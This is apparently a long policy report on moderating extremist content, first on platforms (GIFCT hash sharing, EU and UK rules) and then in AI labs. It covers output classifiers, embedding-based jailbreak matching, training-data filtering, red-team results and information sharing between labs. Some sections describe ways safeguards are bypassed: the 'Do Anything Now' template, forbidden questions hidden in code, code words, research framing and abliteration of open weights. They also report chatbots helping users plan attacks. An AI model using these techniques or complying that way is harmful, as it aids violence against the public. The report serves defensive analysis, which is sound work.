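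That comparison is more convincing for a recording of a murder than for a poem, because the recording has a much clearer victim and much less value as speech. It supports having a shared list but doesn't settle how broad the list should be. The safeguards participants suggested would help with both kinds of material. They included independent oversight, human review of high-risk matches, a way to challenge wrong removals, and public reporting on when companies accept or reject government requests.

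Douek would caution against relying on the oversight body's name. The Global Network Initiative began in 2008, after Yahoo and Google became involved in human rights violations in China, and it reviews whether its member companies keep their commitments. Those reviews were limited by the information reviewers could demand, and they did not reveal how much user data some members were sharing with the US government. That became public only through Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, after which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and founding member, resigned.

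GIFCT's most recent response, *Updates to Our Human Rights Policy* (2026), added a procedure for assessing human rights risks, acting on them and reporting the results. GIFCT also promises measures of how well the technical tools work and a report on what it has done in the five years since the BSR assessment. Figures on government suggestions and disputed entries would address Douek's argument much more directly than a general account of progress.

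### Who defines extremism for a classifier

A company that trains its own classifier doesn't need to agree on a definition with anyone else. It writes the policy, hires the people who label the examples, chooses the threshold and decides when to retrain. It can cover far-right material without waiting for the UN or other companies, and can reverse that decision just as quickly.

The people who label posts have more influence on the definition of extremism than a written policy suggests. Arab annotators in the study by Magdy and colleagues were divided on about 14% of the deleted Facebook posts. A classifier trained on posts like these will learn whichever view prevails among the people the company hired to label them. Two companies with the same policy may therefore apply different definitions if one has reviewers in Casablanca and the other has reviewers in Dublin.

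This arrangement avoids some of the problems of a cartel. One company's error stays on its own services, and a government has to press each company separately. But there is also less scrutiny, because competitors can't see a questionable training label, while other GIFCT members can at least comment on a questionable hash. Government definitions can still enter through company policy. Douek notes that Facebook follows US government designations of terrorist organisations worldwide, so people in other countries are subject to a list that their own governments had no part in writing.

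Companies can also share a definition without a formal agreement by using the same model. Google's technology incubator Jigsaw offers other platforms a classifier for "toxic" comments, called Perspective API, which the Latin American social network Taringa! has used. Researchers found signs that it disadvantages marginalised groups, and any such bias passes to every platform that adopts the tool. A policy-reading model such as gpt-oss-safeguard lets each platform write its own rule, but how the model interprets words like "praise" still depends on one developer's training.

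### Legal pressure to detect

The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content gives part of the decision to national authorities, which can order companies to remove content within one hour. An order applies throughout the EU, and a company that systematically or persistently fails to comply can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

The regulation's definition is narrower than GIFCT's 2021 wording in one respect, because it covers glorifying a terrorist act only if the material thereby advocates terrorist offences and creates a danger that someone will commit one. A video that merely celebrates a past attack could therefore fit GIFCT's label without being terrorist content under EU law. The regulation exempts material shared for journalism, education, art or research, or to counter terrorism.

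The regulation does not require companies to use automated tools or to monitor everything that users post. If an authority finds that a service is exposed to terrorist content, for example because the service has received at least two final removal orders within a year, the company must take measures against such content. The company chooses the measures, which may include hash matching or a classifier. If it uses technical tools, it must provide safeguards such as human oversight.

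The one-hour limit can still push companies towards automation. If an authority ordered the removal of 500 items at once, the number in the French request to the Internet Archive, one reviewer would have about seven seconds for each. A small company would probably remove them all and look for mistakes later. It might also install matching software to avoid receiving such orders.

An order can also have effects beyond the EU. Suppose a national authority orders a GIFCT member to remove a video. If the member removes it, decides that it fits the taxonomy and adds its hash to the database, members elsewhere can find and remove copies outside the authority's jurisdiction. The member makes the taxonomy decision itself, but a company with an hour to comply has little reason to look for grounds to disagree with the authority.

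Britain has gone further towards recommending a particular technology. Ofcom first proposed in 2025 to recommend hash matching for certain services, and the recommendation will become part of its codes of practice unless Parliament rejects it. Under the Online Safety Act, companies don't have to follow a code, but those that do count as having met the corresponding legal duty. A company that chooses another method has to be able to show that it works well enough, so the recommendation will be close to a requirement for small companies without the lawyers or engineers to do that.

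Hash matching needs a list, so the recommendation would also give more influence to whoever maintains one. The British duty covers content that amounts to a terrorism offence under UK law, but GIFCT wrote its taxonomy for companies in many countries. A service that deletes every match from the GIFCT database to satisfy Ofcom could remove videos that are lawful in Britain. To avoid this, it would have to use only the categories that fit British law or have someone review the matches, and a small service may have nobody who can tell which videos are lawful.

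## Screening what AI models produce

Much of what users try to publish on a social media platform is copied from somewhere else, but nearly everything an AI model writes or draws is new, and it is usually made for one person. Hash matching can therefore find much less in a chatbot's output than on Facebook, while classifiers carry over more easily. Unlike a platform, an AI lab can also see the request behind an answer, stop the answer halfway through, and choose what the model learns from.

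### Where matching still works

A language model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones. If it chose between just two words at 100 points in an answer, it could produce 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, versions of that answer. Adding the hash of a variant of the Christchurch video to a database was worthwhile because people kept uploading copies of that variant. A chatbot's answer typically appears only once, so its hash is unlikely to match anything later.

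Images that users upload are the clearest exception. If someone gives a chatbot a frame from the Christchurch video and asks for a caption that praises the gunman, the lab can compute the frame's PDQ hash and look it up just as a platform would. As on platforms, a cropped frame may get through, and a historian who asks where the picture was taken will trigger the same match as the admirer. But the lab also has the user's request, from which it can often tell the two apart. Matching can also catch an image model's output if it is a lightly edited version of a listed picture, but not if it is a newly drawn picture of the same attack.

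A model can also reproduce passages it has memorised, for instance from a bomb-making manual. To catch this, a lab that has the manual can store a hash of every overlapping run of 13 words in it. As the model writes, the software hashes the latest 13 words and looks them up. A copied passage of 200 words contains 188 such runs, so the software could stop the answer after a few matches in a row. If the model changed every tenth word, none of the 188 would match. Runs of eight words would still catch that version, though not a paraphrase, but they would also match more innocent text, such as a standard safety warning.

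Jailbreak prompts are probably the best target for matching, because people copy them from one another. A user typically pastes a well-known template, such as "Do Anything Now", and adds a request. The addition changes the hash of the whole prompt, but the sequences of words in the template still match. One database entry can block thousands of attempts until somebody rewrites the template.

### Similarity search over embeddings

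To find rewritten templates, a lab can compare meanings instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that a neural network computes from a text. Training adjusts the network until texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares the embeddings a and b of two texts by their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ²),

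the same score that TMK+PDQF uses to compare videos. Suppose a listed jailbreak prompt has the embedding (0.80, 0.60, 0.00). The numbers here are invented, and real embeddings are far longer.

| New prompt | Embedding | Similarity to the listed prompt |
|---|---|---:|
| A paraphrase of the jailbreak | (0.70, 0.70, 0.10) | 0.98 |
| A researcher's question about why the jailbreak works | (0.75, 0.55, 0.30) | 0.95 |
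| A request for a soup recipe | (0.10, 0.00, 1.00) | 0.08 |

A threshold of 0.90 would catch the paraphrase, which word matching would miss. It would also catch the researcher, because embeddings usually capture a text's topic better than its writer's intent.

This method is somewhere between a hash list and a classifier. As with a hash list, somebody has to find an example before the software can look for others like it, and a reviewer can see which entry caused a match and delete it. But the software learns from training what makes two texts "similar", as a classifier does, and nobody can read that off as a rule. A lab can add an example within minutes, without retraining. False matches add up as the list grows, as they do with hashes, so a match is a good reason to run a more thorough check but not to refuse.

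### Extremist texts in training data

Labs train language models on huge collections of text, mostly from the web. In an August 2026 study of how well models identify extremist documents, Nikolaev and Mattheis sampled 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection, and estimated that about 100 of them, or one in 2,000, contained extremist narratives or hate speech. Dolma has roughly 5 billion documents, excluding computer code, so that rate would mean 2.5 million such documents. Even if that figure is ten times too high, Dolma contains hundreds of thousands of them.

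The estimate is rough because it depends on the 30 texts that Mattheis read. Only ten of those were extremist, so the rate for extremism alone is closer to one in 3,000. But nobody rechecked the documents that the models passed as harmless, and some of those must be extremist too.

A lab could easily remove known files before training by hashing every document and comparing it with a list of manifestos and manuals. But the GIFCT database covers only about 200 texts, and many of the documents that Mattheis identified were comments on message boards and information sites, which no list would contain. Blocking whole websites wouldn't help much either, since each of these documents came from a different site. One notorious forum, Kiwi Farms, supplied five of the 200,000 documents, though, so all of Dolma may contain roughly 125,000 documents from it.

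None of the ten extremist texts Mattheis read was jihadist propaganda. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms may have kept such propaganda off the public web by enforcing lists of banned organisations, which focus on jihadist groups. If so, AI labs have already benefited from platform moderation. But ten texts are too few to be sure that jihadist material is rare. Even if it made up a quarter of all the extremist texts, a sample of ten would contain none about one time in twenty.

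A classifier could remove much of the rest, and its mistakes would do less harm in a training set than on a platform. The two-model check that Nikolaev and Mattheis used flagged about one document in 1,000, so filtering Dolma this way would remove some 5 million documents, roughly half of them wrongly. Those mistakes would take an extra 0.05% of the text out of the training set without deleting anyone's post, whereas on a platform they would delete millions of posts. The loss matters more if it is concentrated, for example in news about terrorism or in political debate from a region whose text the classifier mislabels.

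It is less clear whether labs should remove all of this material. Models can memorise texts word for word, so Nikolaev and Mattheis worry that even a small amount could resurface in answers. But they leave open whether labs should instead keep such texts and add explanatory context. A model trained without any propaganda might also be worse at recognising it.

### Classifiers that guard a model

The best-documented screens for chatbots come from Anthropic and target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rather than extremism. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one classifier checks prompts before they reach the model and another checks the model's answers.

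Both classifiers start from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. In the version for chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is a harmful category and explaining high-school chemistry is a harmless one. Anthropic had a language model without safety training write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, whereas a platform would collect real posts and have people label them. The team added translations, paraphrases and versions wrapped in known jailbreaks, then trained the classifiers on the result. To cover a new danger, the team edits the constitution and generates new data. Gpt-oss-safeguard, by contrast, takes its policy as an input each time it runs.

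Chatbots show an answer while they are still writing it, so the output classifier has to judge the answer before it is complete. After each token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer as soon as one estimate exceeds the threshold. Since the software can't undo a stop, later training treats the highest estimate so far as the classifier's prediction. This penalises the classifier for giving a high estimate when an alarming word appears in a harmless answer.

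Anthropic first tested a strict prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a practical chatbot. For a time, an engineering mistake also let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

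The team then built a more practical version to screen for chemical weapons content. In an automated test with thousands of jailbreak attempts, the success rate fell from 86% with the model's safety training alone to under 5% with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

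#### The 2026 successor

Attackers found two weaknesses in this design. They could scatter a forbidden question through long computer code, where the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looked harmless on its own. These tricks also made the model's answers worse. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%.

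Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the prompt. Code words are much easier to spot next to the instruction that introduced them. This classifier needed 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so the team put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it to pass on only the suspicious exchanges.

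In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. The guarded model already computes thousands of internal numbers for every token it writes. The probe weights and adds these numbers, like the last step of the simple classifier described earlier, so it needs almost no extra computation. Its scores are averaged over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. When the average is high, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, the software calls a separate classifier and combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe.

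The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
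| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The most impressive result is that the final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier, which makes it practical to check every conversation. The refusal rate also fell, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, but less of that fall is due to the new design than it seems, because the earlier design's rate was only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it.

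One jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is also too few to show that the final version is safer than the others. At the earlier design's rate, attackers would have found about 3.7 jailbreaks on average, with around a 12% chance of finding one or none. The combined results for the three newer designs are stronger evidence, with eight serious jailbreaks where the old rate would have produced about 19. Scoring prompt and answer together probably helps, although the questions and rewards changed between tests. No attack on the final version answered all eight questions, but experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

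#### From weapons to extremism

The method is not limited to weapons. A lab could write a constitution that forbids composing a recruitment message for ISIS and allows explaining how ISIS recruits. But the examples would be harder to generate, since the model would have to know the slang and symbols of each group. They would also be harder to label, because while a purification method is dangerous whoever asks for it, a speech in an extremist's voice might be for a novel, a training course or an actual rally.

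Attackers also need more answers to build a chemical weapon than to make propaganda. Building the weapon takes many steps, and Sharma and colleagues reason that someone who gets good answers to only some of them will fail. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. Someone who wants a single propaganda poster needs only one answer. A screen that lets through a few attacks in a hundred can therefore be a strong defence against weapons programmes but a weak one against propaganda.

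### How models answer extremist requests

Researchers have tested how models respond to requests for extremist content, but there is little published evidence on particular screens. In *XGUARD*, Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,840 prompts asking for propaganda, recruitment, tactical lessons or attack plans, and graded the answers from 0 (refusal) to 4 (recruitment and direct planning). They set the limit of free expression between level 2 (sympathy for extremist views) and level 3 (open propaganda).

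The study tested six small open models and then two simple defences. One retrained the model on safer answers, and the other added safety instructions and examples to the prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that produced extremist content.

| Model | No added defence | After retraining | With added instructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma | 97% | 74% | 83% |
| DeepSeek | 83% | 68% | 44% |
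| Vicuna | 75% | 77% | 71% |
| Mistral | 71% | 76% | 66% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 95% | 73% |
| Llama 3 | 3% | not given | not given |

Retraining made three of the five models worse, so a lab can't assume that a defence that helps one model will help another. The rates need some caution, because many of the answers from Gemma and DeepSeek were at levels 2 and 3, and the line for free expression falls between those levels. Llama 3 was also used to detect extremist content, which may have made its own score look better than it should. All six models are far behind current ones.

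The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten commercial chatbots in November and December 2025. The test used 18 scenarios and fake user profiles, some of them of minors, according to Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped users plan violence in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. According to DIGIT, Anthropic's Claude refused 68% of the time and discouraged the user 76% of the time, so in at least 8% of its replies it advised against violence without refusing to help. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Google and OpenAI said they had since released safer models.

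In May 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, the auditing agency of Congress, tested newer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Posing as ordinary users, they got all four to help plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the power grid, according to Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*. This took less than half a day, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026).

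The largest tests come from Tech Against Terrorism, which also maintains the hash list described earlier. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) covers 27 models and almost 2,500 single questions, with no jailbreaks or follow-up questions. About a third of the responses gave an attacker more than a web search easily would. The models refused fully in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content, so a lab that counts refusals by their first sentence will overestimate how often its model refuses.

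Describing the same request as research raised the share of answers in which models complied from 17% to 42%. Researchers do ask such questions, but a chatbot usually has only the user's word that the purpose is research. Platforms also have trouble judging context, but they can at least look at an archive's channel and its history. A lab could verify some researchers' identities and give them wider access, but it would then refuse others who have equally good reasons.

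The models refused about 80% of questions on explosives but only about a third of those on edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and buying firearms. Labs have evidently concentrated on the most recognisable threats.

In October the organisation published results for more than 130 models, and three in five failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* defines failing as scoring below 90 out of 100 or giving a single complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. A model that gives such an answer to one mass-casualty question in 200 would fail 78% of the time if the test contained 300 of them. A standard this strict is reasonable where one answer could contribute to many deaths, but the pass rate doesn't show how often an ordinary attempt to get harmful help succeeds.

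*Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, counts at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. The count can't show whether the AI made any of the plots more dangerous than a search engine would have.

### Propaganda that looks harmless

Screens built to detect weapons and explicit violence miss much of what extremists make with AI. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), from the online extremism research network VOX-Pol, describes how jihadist supporters avoid gore and generate images of lions, horses and masked riders, which followers recognise from official ISIS propaganda. Some generate images of luxurious rooms with a television showing a propaganda video. Far-right users have made pictures of the Christchurch gunman riding a child's pink bicycle,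 often with the number of people he killed written across them. Some images of this kind drew thousands of reactions on platforms such as TikTok.

The lab and the platform each have evidence that the other lacks. A platform receives only a picture of a man on a bicycle, while the lab also has the prompt, which may name the gunman. No lab can refuse to draw lions, and a picture of lions becomes propaganda only when someone adds a religious chant and posts it to an ISIS channel, which the platform can see but the lab can't.

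*Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026), the second part of the same series, published on 28 October, recommends that developers test separately for the language, symbols and habits of each kind of extremist instead of treating "violent extremist content" as one general category. It also recommends that developers publish the tests in the documents that accompany new models and draw on outside researchers, and that AI labs and platforms share signals. The uneven refusal rates for different weapons support the case for more specific tests, but they don't show whether such tests would reduce misuse. Tests for individual symbols would also need constant updating, as a classifier's training data does.

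### What a wrong refusal or a miss costs

When YouTube wrongly deletes a video from Syria, an archive can notice that it is missing and YouTube can restore it. When a chatbot wrongly refuses to tell a teacher how ISIS recruits teenagers, there is no post to restore and often no way to appeal. The teacher can usually rephrase the question or try another chatbot, so the harm to one person tends to be small. But nobody outside the lab can count refusals the way Syrian Archive counts missing videos. If a classifier wrongly blocks Arabic questions about politics, each user sees only their own case, so the pattern is hard to notice.

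Small rates still affect many people. In ten million conversations, 0.38% would be 38,000 added refusals and 0.05% would be 5,000.

The consequences of a miss differ even more between platforms and AI labs. Imran Ahmed, who heads the CCDH, said in Khaleej Times' *AI chatbots offer children harm as if it were help* (2026), "Social media broadcasts to billions, AI whispers to one." A propaganda video that a platform misses can reach a large audience, but the platform can still limit the damage by deleting it an hour later. When a lab misses an answer about where to place a bomb, the answer reaches one person, who may act on it, and the lab can't take it back.

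A propaganda post written by a chatbot still has to pass a platform's screening before it reaches an audience, but nobody outside the lab will check an attack plan that stays in a private conversation. Labs therefore have more reason to be strict about attack planning and instructions than about propaganda.

Suppose wrongly refusing a request does 1 unit of harm and answering a malicious one does M units. Refusing then does less harm on average when the probability that the request is malicious exceeds 1/(1 + M). With invented values of M, that threshold is 20% for a request for a slogan (M = 4) and about 0.1% for a request for help with a mass-casualty attack (M = 1,000). The exact figures depend on those values, but no single threshold for "extremism" could suit both requests.

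Rephrasing helps attackers as well as teachers, because someone who fails can try again at once. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts would succeed is slightly better than even. A lab that checks each message separately won't notice the failed attempts that came before a success.

### Conversation context and privacy

A user might ask when a synagogue is fullest, whether its doors lock from the inside and where to buy a hunting knife. Each question is harmless on its own, but together they look like a plan if the user began by ranting about Jews. The CCDH's testers gave such clues, including racist remarks and the vocabulary of incels (a misogynist online subculture), and most of the chatbots helped anyway.

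A chatbot can also make a user's views more extreme over the course of a conversation without any single reply breaking a rule. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports on Elevate, a benchmark that tested 11 chatbots for this risk. It comes from the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the international response to the 2019 attack. A classifier for finished posts does not assess how an exchange develops, which is where this danger lies.

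How much privacy users lose depends on how the lab screens their conversations. Software can score a conversation as it happens without storing it or showing it to anyone. But the lab has to store messages to connect those from different days, and a staff member usually has to read them to decide whether a threat is real. That reading is intrusive because people tell chatbots things they would never post. GIFCT's working group on AI acknowledges that putting users' privacy first can limit what a company is able to monitor.

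The hardest decision comes after detection, when a lab must choose whether to report a user to the police. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes an attack whose perpetrator had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it. OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting the local police, but the company did not. That looks like an obvious mistake in hindsight, though the choice is harder to make beforehand. Real attackers are so rare among users that even an accurate monitor would mostly flag people who are angry, curious or writing fiction, and wrongly sending the police to someone is a much worse error than wrongly refusing a request. A lab could report users only when trained staff find a specific target and signs of preparation, and otherwise limit itself to refusals or account restrictions.

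### Models that run without the developer's screen

All these checks depend on the conversation passing through the lab's computers. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately. The input and output classifiers are separate programs, so they aren't included with the weights. Even a probe that uses the model's internal numbers works only if whoever runs the model chooses to switch it on. The developer can't see the conversations, close an account or recall the weights.

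The weights do include the model's trained tendency to refuse, but people can remove it with free tools, a process known as abliteration. Two models altered this way complied with 89% and 100% of requests in Tech Against Terrorism's July test. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 on the organisation's scale before the change and about 3 after it, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*. These scores mainly reflect how readily a model complies. A small model that answers everything may still lack the knowledge to help much with a complicated attack, though it can write propaganda well.

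Platforms had a similar problem, because ISIS supporters could move to small services with few moderators. A small service can join GIFCT and start checking uploads, but nobody can add a screen to a model on someone else's computer. Tech Against Terrorism doesn't want to ban open models and instead proposes measures where people distribute and evaluate them. Websites that host models could refuse altered versions, and developers could test how easily a model's safeguards can be removed before they publish it. Companies that sell access to open models can run their own screens, and gpt-oss-safeguard is available for this for free.

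Filtering the training data would affect every copy of the weights, including altered ones. Abliteration can't give a model knowledge it never had, but a user who has the manuals that were filtered out can train the model further on them or paste them into the prompt.

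## What AI labs can share with each other

A user refused by one chatbot can ask another the same question seconds later. Platforms had a similar problem with propaganda, which they addressed partly by sharing a list of hashes. AI labs have also begun to share information, mainly about jailbreaks and attempts to copy their models, but they have not announced a common list that each lab checks when a user sends a message.

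### Six things a lab could share

A lab could give other labs hashes of known files, examples of jailbreaks, account indicators (such as email addresses, payment details and network addresses), labelled test sets, written policies or trained classifiers. Most entries in the table are inferences from how hash lists and classifiers have performed on platforms.

| Shared material | What it reveals | How fast it ages | How an error spreads |
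|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of known files | Little about users, though a perceptual hash can hint at the picture | Slowly, since people repost attack videos for years | Every lab that acts on matches mistreats the same file |
| Jailbreak examples | A working attack on at least one model | Within weeks or months, as labs fix models and attackers reword prompts | Harmless prompts that resemble the example cause refusals at several labs |
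| Account indicators | Who a user is, and that a lab suspects them | Within days for a throwaway address, over years for a person's main one | One person loses access to several services |
| Labelled test sets | What labs consider dangerous, and often how to ask for it | Over months, or at once if a lab trains on the answers | Labs adjust their screens towards the same wrong labels |
| Written policies | Where a lab draws its lines | Slowly, until groups, symbols or laws change | Labs that copy a badly drawn rule refuse the same acceptable requests |
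| Trained classifiers | What gets past the screen, if attackers obtain a copy | Gradually, as language drifts | All users of the classifier miss and refuse the same things |

A great advantage of sharing jailbreak examples is that the receiving lab can check them without trusting the sender. It can run the prompt on its own model and see whether the model answers a question it should refuse. The lab can't check an account indicator, such as an email address, this way. An address marked "planning an attack" is no evidence without the conversation behind it, and sending the conversation would intrude much more on the user's privacy.

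Hashing an email address before sharing it protects the user less than it seems to. People use only a few billion email addresses, far fewer than the number of possible pictures, and many of those addresses have leaked. Anyone who holds the shared list can hash a billion known addresses in minutes and see which ones are on it.

Labs can easily overlook errors in a test set because they use the set to find errors in their screens. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 labels in a shared set are wrong. A screen that judged every item correctly would score 95%. A lab that kept adjusting its screen until it scored 98% would have trained it to repeat at least 60 of the 100 mistakes.

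Some classifiers can't be shared. The probe in Anthropic's newest screen reads the internal activations of one particular model, so it would be useless on another lab's model. A classifier that reads only the text of a conversation works with any chatbot.

### What the labs already exchange

#### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* divides into three categories:

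- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, along with information about who may be responsible.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in developing biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

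Extremism fits these categories only partly. A jailbreak that produces propaganda usually works on other subjects too, so it would count as a vulnerability. But the agreement doesn't clearly cover someone who asks three chatbots in plain words for help with a knife attack, because that person isn't exploiting a flaw, breaking into a model or using a capability that could kill thousands. The labs might still very much want to warn one another about them.

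Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols by February 2026, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum also used the exchange to prepare test datasets and guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security whose answers could help with either research or an attack. It planned to try sharing with AI companies outside the Forum next.

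The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses of the shared material, all restricted to safety and security. They include detecting threats, testing models, and fine-tuning models to close known safety gaps. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. Neither the February update nor the May brief gives the number of items shared or the number that turned out to be wrong. Outsiders therefore know even less about this exchange than about the GIFCT database, whose size and labels GIFCT publishes.

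#### Model copying

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three labs were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a large number of another model's answers. The labs call it adversarial when it breaks their terms of service.

The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) described the practice in a joint advisory that September. They accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly spread their requests over several labs, cloud services and resellers so that none of these providers would see the whole campaign.

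This is the labs' closest equivalent to signal sharing between platforms. It also protects their revenue, which gives them a stronger commercial reason to cooperate than extremist content does. Copying could count as unauthorised access under the 2025 agreement, but the dangers the Forum named when announcing it were weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks. Within about a year, cooperation through the Forum had grown to include work that also helps its members against competitors.

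#### Talks on common standards

In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). According to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, the three labs had been discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing that month.

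Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. It would have no government oversight, and the labs have not said how it would enforce its standards.

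The plan is for a body that sets rules, whereas GIFCT gives its members material to search for. The two approaches could complement each other, since labs can compare incidents more easily if they all define an incident the same way.

#### ROOST and Lantern

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that started in 2025 and shares software instead of signals. It offers free, open-source moderation tools, such as a console for reviewing flagged items, and it worked with OpenAI on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard. A small lab can install these tools without telling anyone about its users, and it keeps control of its own rules. But the tools don't include warnings about newly circulating jailbreaks.

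Lantern lets companies warn each other, but only about child sexual exploitation. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched it in 2023 so that companies could share email addresses, usernames, hashes and keywords connected with abuse. If a games company catches an adult grooming children, it can alert the messaging service where the conversation probably continued. The recipient has to investigate under its own rules before it acts on the alert.

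Lantern is a better model than a hash database for labs that want to warn each other about a person. But Lantern deals with child sexual exploitation, which is illegal almost everywhere and which no legitimate political movement defends. A shared list of suspected extremists would include many more disputed cases.

#### AI companies in GIFCT

GIFCT says five of its members provide AI services. Anthropic, which joined in 2025, is not among the members that use the hash database or are connecting to it, but neither are the six other companies that joined that year. The most likely explanation is that connecting takes time, so Anthropic's absence is not good evidence that it considers hashes useless for a chatbot.

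An AI lab can benefit from GIFCT's alerts even without the database. In September 2025 GIFCT introduced the Digital Footprint Incident, a type of alert for cases in which the attacker was very active online but did not film the attack. GIFCT used it once that year, after an attack in Evergreen, Colorado. A lab that receives such an alert could check whether the attacker had used its chatbot, which no hash would reveal.

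In December 2025, GIFCT's working group on AI proposed a central hub to give members threat indicators, a dataset of incidents, and common test scenarios for comparing models. Under the proposal, GIFCT would later try to trace propaganda and recruitment campaigns across services without identifying individuals, using signs such as bot-like activity or suspicious fine-tuning. None of GIFCT's working groups for 2026 is devoted to AI, although one on signals will discuss how to share web addresses and follow users' movements between platforms.

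### Testing the case for a GIFCT for AI labs

A shared database is worth building if abusers move between labs, the same items keep turning up, the labs judge those items correctly, and the recipients use those judgements carefully. The evidence from platforms and AI labs is much stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

#### Abusers move between labs

The British government counted more than 400 platforms that ISIS supporters used in 2017. Supporters often posted links on one platform to files stored on another. The distillation campaigns are the best evidence that some abusers of AI also spread their activity across services. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the campaigns' software automatically switched to another route when a lab blocked one.

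Extremists have less need to be organised than companies that copy models. Copying a model takes millions of answers, while somebody planning an attack may need only a few and might get them from the first chatbot they try. If it refuses, trying another is an obvious next step, because chatbots differ so much in what they refuse. There is good reason to expect extremists to move between labs, but little direct evidence of how often they do.

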